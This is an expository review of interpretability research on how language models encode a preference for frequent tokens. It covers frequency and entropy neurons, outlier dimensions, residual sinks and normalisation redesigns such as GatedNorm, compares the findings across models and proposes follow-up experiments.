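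The neuron's output weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones, yet the predictions end up closer to the corpus frequencies. This can happen if the model favours common tokens too strongly. For example, if "the" is 100 times as common as some other word but the model makes it 1,000 times as probable, lowering "the" brings the prediction closer to the real ratio. In a passage where the model gives "the" too little probability, the same change would make the prediction worse.

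Stolfo and colleagues conclude that Pythia-410M over-predicts common tokens on average, while GPT-2's average predictions nearly match the corpus. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a rare word can receive far too little probability in most passages and still have the right average if it receives enough in the few passages where it fits.

### How entropy neurons differ

Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which change how confident a prediction is without directly favouring common or rare tokens. Entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons because they have large output weights but hardly affect the logits. Training penalises large weights, so we would expect these weights to shrink if they were useless.

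In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This makes the hidden state longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. If two tokens have logits of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 88%. If the division halves both logits, that probability falls to 73%, but the token still ranks first.

To confirm that the effect passes through the normalisation, the researchers ablated the neurons while keeping LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The researchers also gave GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, and its predictions became very confident during the repetition. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, entropy during the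 repetition fell by up to 70%.

The bias vector complicates this picture, because LayerNorm adds it after the division. With $s$ for the divisor, a logit is

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in D} \gamma_i (x_i - \mu)\, u_{ti} + b_t$$

As $s$ grows, the first term shrinks and $b_t$ stays the same. In GPT-2 small, $b_t$ closely follows word frequency, so an entropy neuron should flatten predictions and also push them towards common words. This could be why entropy neurons in GPT-2 small changed the distance from the unigram distribution much more than token frequency neurons did. Repeating the ablations without $\beta$ would test this.

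### Whether the neurons write to outlier dimensions

Macocco and colleagues ask whether their outlier dimensions and the token frequency neurons belong to the same mechanism, and leave the question to later work. A first check is to calculate how much of a neuron's output goes to the outlier dimensions:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in O} w_i^2}{\sum_{i \in D} w_i^2}$$

In Pythia-12B, a neuron that wrote equally to all dimensions would have a share of 36/5,120, or 0.7%. A much higher share would suggest that the neuron acts through the outlier dimensions, but contributions to several of these dimensions can cancel in the logits, as they may in OPT. A better test would be to ablate the neuron while holding the outlier dimensions at their original values. If the predictions then stayed nearly as far from the unigram distribution as before, that would mean the neuron acts mainly through the outlier dimensions.

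Both parts of the test must be run on the same model. The token frequency neurons were found in GPT-2 small and two small Pythia models, and the outlier dimensions in much larger models, so one would first have to look for outlier dimensions in the small models or for token frequency neurons in Pythia-12B.

The two kinds of ablation also find different things. A neuron that was equally active in every passage would be well suited to giving common words a constant bonus, but Stolfo and colleagues would have missed it because they used mean-ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average. Token frequency neurons may therefore adjust the preference for common words from passage to passage, while other weights supply the constant part. If so, and if the outlier dimensions really are nearly constant, these neurons should write mostly to the other dimensions.

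In its review of earlier work on word frequency inside language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the relevant neurons as coordinated but scattered, with no evidence that they form a dedicated module. Macocco and colleagues, by contrast, describe the outlier dimensions as a specialised module.

### Single dimensions or directions

Neurons and biases can spread their output over all dimensions, so the preference for common words may be easier to describe as a direction. The vector that Wu and colleagues reconstructed from the token frequencies $p$ of a large corpus is one such direction. They call it the "average token" and calculate it from the unembedding matrix $W$:

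$$\hat h = W^{+} \log p = \sum_k \frac{a_k \cdot \log p}{\sigma_k}\, v_k$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the activations whose logits come closest to $\log p$. The pattern of logits that the direction $v_k$ produces is $a_k$. The frequent tokens depend most on the directions with the largest and smallest singular values $\sigma_k$.

When the unembedding matrix turns $\hat h$ into logits, it multiplies each component by $\sigma_k$, which cancels the earlier division by $\sigma_k$. Removing direction $k$ therefore changes the logits by $(a_k \cdot \log p)\,a_k$, whatever the singular value, so the effect at the lower edge must come from the logit patterns themselves. A real activation would have to be large along a direction there to have the same effect.

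Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this by removing the edges from vectors that models compute for real texts. Before the removal, the tokens that best matched Llama's vector for a paragraph about interpreting activations were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". Afterwards, the best matches included "activations" and "representations".

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 49 datasets that measure how well such vectors capture meaning. Removing half the directions, taken from both edges, raised the average score from 50.1 to 54.6. Taking that half only from the lower edge raised it to 53.2, and taking it only from the upper edge lowered it to 47.5. The lower edge therefore seems to contain more of the unwanted frequency information, although these tasks don't measure next-token prediction.

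This result seems to conflict with the finding that entropy neurons write to the lowest end of the spectrum because it has almost no effect on the logits. But the two findings come mostly from different models, and they are compatible if ordinary activations in these directions have little effect and only very large ones favour common tokens.

In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted essentially the same vector by least squares, using the most common 70% of each vocabulary. They found that it reproduces the unigram distribution well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The fit was poor for untrained models, so the good fit in trained ones isn't simply a result of having thousands of numbers to adjust. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the fit improved mostly within the first few hundred training steps. Outlier dimensions became numerous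 in Pythia-12B only between steps 2,000 and 4,000. If Pythia-12B follows the same course as the smaller models, the direction existed before the outlier dimensions did, which would account for the model's early preference for "the" and "of".

Liu and colleagues then split the last-layer vector into a part along this direction $d$ and a perpendicular part:

$$c = \lambda d + c_\perp$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much of the frequency pattern a prediction includes. At 1, the first part gives tokens their full corpus frequencies, at 0 it contributes nothing, and below 0 it favours rare tokens. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ in Llama models started high and fell as the text continued, until it levelled off. In Llama-3.1-70B it became negative. It jumped back up where the researchers spliced in a different article, and it stayed high in a small Llama model when they shuffled the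 tokens. $\lambda$ therefore depends on how informative the context is, not only on its length.

Two explanations could reconcile the decline in $\lambda$ with the constant bonus that Macocco and colleagues observed. The bonus may only look constant because they always used 100 words of coherent context, by which point $\lambda$ has probably fallen most of the way to its final level. Or the outlier dimensions may stay constant while the remaining dimensions cause the whole decline, since $\lambda$ combines both. Measuring the outlier contribution to "the" after 5, 20 and 100 words would distinguish the two cases.

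The two parts of the split are perpendicular as activations, but their logits can still be related because the unembedding matrix stretches some directions far more than others. The perpendicular part can therefore still favour common tokens, so a low $\lambda$ doesn't prove that a prediction is free of that preference.

Changing $\lambda$ while a model runs gives better evidence that the direction matters. Reducing $\lambda$ improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to school-level maths problems, while increasing it made them worse. Changes of matching size along random directions also made the answers worse, so the improvement was specific to this direction. The ablations of outlier dimensions had no such control.

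Any fixed set of activations is a direction, so calling the preference a single direction is a weak claim. If Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions had the same values in every passage, they would form a direction with 36 non-zero entries. The disagreement is over how much of the preference for common words lies in those entries. Results from Gemma suggest that the share can be small, since Liu and colleagues found the frequency direction in Gemma-3, while the outlier dimensions of Gemma-2-9B add almost nothing to the logits. The share is probably larger in Pythia, and one could measure it by zeroing the 36 entries of $d$ and checking how well the rest still reproduces the corpus frequencies.

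## Qwen and other recent models: persistent outliers that rescale the other dimensions

Dimension 1423 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has a high value at most tokens, whatever the text. Qiu and colleagues, a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, found similar dimensions in Qwen3-Next (dimension 1572), OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. They call these dimensions residual sinks, after the residual stream, another name for the hidden state. They think a residual sink contributes little content of its own. It affects the other dimensions because the next normalisation divides them all by a number that depends on its size.

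The researchers found these dimensions by running the four models on the same texts, averaging each dimension's absolute value over all tokens and layers, and sorting the dimensions by that average. In Qwen3-235B, dimension 1423 is also one of two dimensions with massive activations, which exceed 1,000 at the first token. But residual sinks can occur without massive activations, and both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have residual sinks. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention that can weaken attention's output, and its largest activation is only 38.5. GPT-OSS has a learned entry that absorbs surplus attention, so it doesn't need massive activations either.

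### How one large value shrinks the others

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. For the invented vector (1, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is 1 and nothing changes. For (1, 1, 1, 10), it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 100}{4}} \approx 5.07$$

so the ordinary entries shrink to about 0.20 and the outlier to 1.97. RMSNorm then multiplies each dimension by its learned weight. If the weights are 1 for the ordinary dimensions and 0.004 for the outlier, the result is about (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.008). The outlier has reduced the other entries to a fifth of their size and has almost vanished itself.

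The weight of 0.004 comes from a model with 24.6 billion parameters that Qiu and colleagues trained, in which dimension 304 was a residual sink. Most normalisation weights stayed near 1, but the weight for dimension 304 was far from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

They also derived a limit on the size of the output. Let $r$ be the outlier's absolute value divided by the length of the whole vector, $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest normalisation weight in absolute value, and $\epsilon$ an upper limit on the outlier's weight as a fraction of $\gamma_{\max}$. Then the root mean square of the output is at most

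$$\gamma_{\max} \sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.985 and the limit is 0.17, which is also the actual value because the three ordinary weights are equal. With an outlier weight of 1, the limit would be 1 however large the outlier was. RMSNorm alone always produces a vector of the same overall size, so a growing outlier only takes a larger share of it, but the small outlier weight lets the whole output shrink.

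If a sink always shrank the other dimensions by the same factor, smaller normalisation weights could replace it. But a sink can also preserve differences in size that RMSNorm would otherwise remove, which fixed weights cannot do. For example, RMSNorm turns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2) into the same vector. If the last entry of each is replaced with an outlier of 10, the other entries become 0.20 in the first vector and 0.38 in the second, so most of the difference survives. This might be one reason models keep a large, steady value in one dimension. Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why training needs rescaling, and they list this as a limitation.

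### Training models with smaller outliers

To test whether the outliers are useful, Qiu and colleagues changed the design of a model with 2 billion parameters and trained each version on 120 billion tokens. Some versions used gated attention, as Qwen3-Next does. Gated attention removes most massive activations but leaves the residual sinks. The table compares each altered design with the unaltered model with the same kind of attention. The loss is the average surprisal of the correct token, so lowering it by 0.006 raises the probability of a typical correct token by about 0.6%.

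| Attention | Change to the design | Largest activation | Final loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Standard | Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
| Standard | clipping at 10 or 100 | | training diverged | |
| Standard | clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Gated | none | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| Gated | Dynamic Tanh replaces RMSNorm | 32 | 2.041 | +0.084 |
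| Gated | clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated | clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

(For the first Dynamic Tanh model, the paper prints a difference of +0.259, but the two losses it reports differ by 0.252.)

Dynamic Tanh squashes each dimension separately using $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, so a large value in one dimension cannot affect the others. When it replaced RMSNorm, the outliers almost disappeared and the model predicted much worse, which is consistent with the rescaling account. But the comparison changes several things at once. The standard-attention version trained successfully only at a learning rate about a ninth of the original model's, which may explain part of the gap. RMSNorm also controls the size of each layer's input, with or without outliers, and replacing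 it removes that control. The unnormalised model with 1.2 billion parameters described earlier had far smaller outliers and predicted text as well as a normalised one, because its designers limited the layer updates in another way. Not every good model therefore needs outliers that work through normalisation.

Clipping keeps RMSNorm but caps every value in the hidden state at a threshold. With standard attention, a cap of 100 or lower made training diverge. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the instability comes mainly from disrupting attention, and that residual sinks also contribute, but less. The second part is less certain because they report one loss per design and don't estimate how much it varies between runs. Clipping may also fail to prevent rescaling. RMSNorm depends only on the ratios between entries, so (0.1,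 0.1, 0.1, 1) gives the same output as (1, 1, 1, 10), and a model with a cap of 10 can still rescale by keeping its other values small.

### Moving the outlier into a weight

PreAffine multiplies the hidden state by an extra learned vector $\lambda$ before normalising it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

With $\lambda$ = (1, 1, 1, 10), a hidden state of (1, 1, 1, 1) enters the normalisation as (1, 1, 1, 10). The normalisation shrinks the other entries as before, but the hidden state no longer contains an outlier. If models produce outliers to rescale the other entries, they should use $\lambda$ instead. They did, and the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 with no increase in the loss.

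The same thing happened in the 24.6-billion-parameter model, where the peak fell from 1,960 to 988 and no dimension was persistently large any more. One entry of $\lambda$ grew to 7.19, while the ordinary normalisation weight for that dimension was 0.06. Large activations appeared in the first tenth of training and then faded quickly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model used them until $\lambda$ had grown enough to replace them.

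GatedNorm gives the model a direct way to rescale. After each normalisation, a small network reads the normalised vector $y$ and computes a gate for every dimension:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to, for example, 16 numbers, swish is a smooth activation function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result to full width. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The gates add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model. (The paper gives the share as 2%.)

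GatedNorm also removed the persistent outlier from the larger model, so a tiny normalisation weight was no longer needed to suppress it. The weight furthest from 1 was then 0.73. The paper calls 0.73 a deviation from 1, but compares it with 0.004 and 0.06, which are weights.

The lower loss with GatedNorm is weaker evidence for the rescaling account than it seems. An outlier divides all the other dimensions by the same number, whereas separate gates can scale each of thousands of dimensions differently. Qiu and colleagues also tried a single gate for the whole vector, which is the closest substitute for an outlier. It reduced the residual sinks about as much as the separate gates did, but left the loss close to that of the original model. This fits their account well, because a single scaling factor was enough to make the outliers largely unnecessary. The improvement in prediction came from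 the extra flexibility of the separate gates.

Another experiment changed the activation function in the feed-forward networks. Most recent models use SwiGLU, which can produce very large values. Replacing it with a bounded version, GLU, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. Qiu and colleagues attribute the usual advantage of SwiGLU to its ability to produce the outliers needed for rescaling. But once the model had gated attention, GLU was slightly better than SwiGLU (a loss of 1.955 compared with 1.957). That model's normalisation layers had no gates yet, so the result is stronger evidence about attention sinks than about residual sinks.

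On 11 benchmarks, the 24.6-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7 with gated attention alone, 53.0 with PreAffine and 54.8 with GatedNorm. The researchers then stored the weights and activations in 4 bits, after a smoothing step that moves some of the quantisation difficulty from activations to weights. The averages fell to 51.2, 50.2 and 53.6 respectively. PreAffine's average fell the most, although PreAffine had removed the visible outliers from the hidden state. The extreme values return when the model multiplies the hidden state by $\lambda$, so they still reach the normalisation.

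### Different layers and different weights

*Basic facts about language model internals*, an overview by the AI research company Conjecture, had suggested that outlier dimensions might have a "large-scale bias or normalization role". The frequency account develops the idea of bias, and the rescaling account develops the idea of normalization. The two accounts can both be true. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions contribute directly to the logits, whereas Qiu, in a 2026 talk, described outliers as rescaling factors "rather than direct semantic contributors". But a fixed increase in the logit of "the" is hardly a semantic contribution, and Qiu claims only that rescaling is the primary function of outliers.

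The two studies also looked for outliers in different places. Qiu and colleagues averaged over all layers, which favours dimensions that are large throughout the network. Most of the outlier dimensions in Pythia's last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, so an average could miss them. If ordinary values are equally large in all 37 hidden states, a dimension that is seven times the ordinary size in the last state and ordinary in the rest has an average only 16% above normal. Qiu and colleagues also measured the hidden state before normalisation, whereas Macocco and colleagues measured the last layer after it.

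That difference matters because of the normalisation weights. With a weight of 0.004 in the final normalisation, a dimension would have to be 250 times as large as an ordinary one beforehand to be the same size afterwards. To stand out as much as Pythia's outlier dimensions do, by a factor roughly estimated at seven, it would have to be about 1,750 times as large. Pythia's final normalisation, by contrast, has unusually large weights on many of its outlier dimensions. A typical residual sink is therefore unlikely to be one of Macocco and colleagues' outlier dimensions if the final normalisation suppresses it as the earlier ones do. Qiu and colleagues don't specify whether the weights they show include those of the final normalisation, and a model could suppress a dimension at the input to every layer but not at the output.

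Macocco and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-14B, while Qiu and colleagues studied two later models with different designs, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next. Neither group tested the other's models, so nobody has shown that the same dimension is both a residual sink and a source of the bonus for common tokens.

### Lost rescaling cannot explain the lost accuracy

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero after the final normalisation. This left the scale of the other dimensions unchanged, so a loss of rescaling cannot have caused the damage. The order of these steps follows from their appendix, where they compute the logits directly from the last-layer activations.

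The results with random dimensions support this reading. When the researchers kept only a few random dimensions, the probabilities were almost uniform. If they had zeroed the other values before the final normalisation, the normalisation would have enlarged the remaining values until the vector reached its usual size. We would then expect more widely spread logits and much less even probabilities.

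For Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, the order of the two steps would not even affect accuracy. RMSNorm has no added constant, so zeroing the outlier dimensions first gives the logits

$$\text{logit}_t' = \frac{1}{s'} \sum_{i \in R} \gamma_i x_i u_{ti}$$

where $s'$ is the new root mean square. Zeroing them afterwards gives the same sum divided by the original root mean square $s$. Dividing all logits by a different positive number changes the model's confidence but not the order of the tokens. The lower accuracy, the greater variety of predictions and the lower slope against word frequency would all be the same. Only the surprisal values would differ. This argument doesn't hold exactly for Pythia, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before dividing and adds a constant afterwards.

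The ablation cannot test rescaling in the earlier layers, because each of them had already received its input at the normal scale.

### One dimension could do both

A single outlier dimension could both raise the score of "the" and rescale the other dimensions. If the outlier in (1, 1, 1, 10) grows to 20, the normalised values of the other entries fall from 0.20 to 0.10, while the outlier's rises only from 1.97 to 1.99. It can never exceed 2, the square root of the number of dimensions. If the final normalisation gives this dimension an ordinary weight and "the" has a higher unembedding weight in it than other tokens, the dimension adds almost the same amount to the score of "the" after the outlier doubles. The other dimensions contribute about half as much, so the prediction depends less on the context and moves towards common tokens.

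This would also help explain how a model with RMSNorm could keep its bonus steady. Once an outlier makes up most of the vector's length, its normalised value stays nearly the same even if the raw value varies a lot. Pythia's outlier dimensions are probably less dominant. By the rough estimate used earlier, they account for about a quarter of the squared length of the last-layer vector. If the final normalisation treated all dimensions alike, doubling all 36 outliers would raise their contributions by about half and shrink the others by about a quarter, and both changes would be large enough to matter.

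### Separating the two effects

The easiest first check would be to read the final normalisation weight for dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B. If the weight is near 0.004, the dimension is very unlikely to have a large direct effect on the logits. If it is near 1 or above, it would be worth applying Macocco and colleagues' rule to the model's last layer to see whether the dimension qualifies as an outlier there.

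A fuller experiment would separate the outlier's own contribution to the logits from its effect on the divisor. For the vector (1, 1, 1, 10), with all normalisation weights equal to 1, there are four combinations:

| Divisor | Outlier's own contribution | Ordinary entries | Outlier entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes the outlier | kept | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| includes the outlier | removed | 0.20 | 0 |
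| excludes the outlier | kept | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| excludes the outlier | removed | 1.15 | 0 |

Macocco and colleagues compared the first two combinations. Testing the third would show the effect of removing the rescaling while keeping the bonus. In this example, the ordinary entries grow almost sixfold relative to the outlier, so common tokens would be favoured less even though their bonus is unchanged. The experiment should therefore record both which tokens the model predicts and how confident it is. Researchers could repeat it at the input to each earlier layer, where Qiu and colleagues expect the rescaling to matter, although later layers would then process the change.

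*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Ablating the entropy neurons in these versions had almost no effect, which confirms that those neurons act through the normalisation. A version of Pythia without normalisation would allow the same test for outlier dimensions. If they still raised the score of "the", the bonus could not depend on rescaling. Fine-tuning might change the outlier dimensions, so one would have to identify them again in the new model.

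### Where the preference for common tokens goes

Models with smaller outliers must still favour common tokens. In Pythia, removing the outlier dimensions raised the median surprisal from 1.9 to 2.8, whereas GatedNorm, which shrinks the outliers, lowered the average loss by 0.006. A model that had lost much of its preference for "the" and the comma could hardly match the original model's loss. Either other dimensions supply this preference, or the smaller outliers still supply enough of it.

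Qiu and colleagues did not test which. They measured the loss, the size of the activations and benchmark scores, but not how often the models predict common tokens or which dimensions are responsible. Other work on reducing outliers uses similar measures. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a second softmax sets how much each layer takes from the earlier ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, this design raised the average kurtosis from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers.

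They traced the problem to the rule that softmax weights must add up to 1, even when no token or layer has anything useful to offer. Their remedy adds 1 to the denominator:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Two tokens with scores of −3 would each receive half of the attention under ordinary softmax, but only 4.5% under this version, which leaves the remaining 91% unassigned. Together with a rule that gives less weight to layers that often leave attention unassigned, the change cut kurtosis by 96% on average across versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4. Perplexity after quantization also improved, but perplexity does not measure which dimensions favour common tokens.

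The models that Qiu and colleagues trained would be well suited to answering this, since they differ mainly in how they handle outliers. The 24.6-billion-parameter model, which has separate input and output embeddings, is more promising than the 2-billion-parameter model, which ties them. OPT and Gemma also tie them, and their outlier dimensions add almost nothing to the logits. One could identify the last-layer outlier dimensions in the larger model's original and GatedNorm versions, after any final gate, and compare the slope between predictions and word frequency before and after removing them. If both versions started with similar slopes but the removal greatly reduced only the original's, GatedNorm would have moved the preference for frequent tokens into ordinary dimensions.
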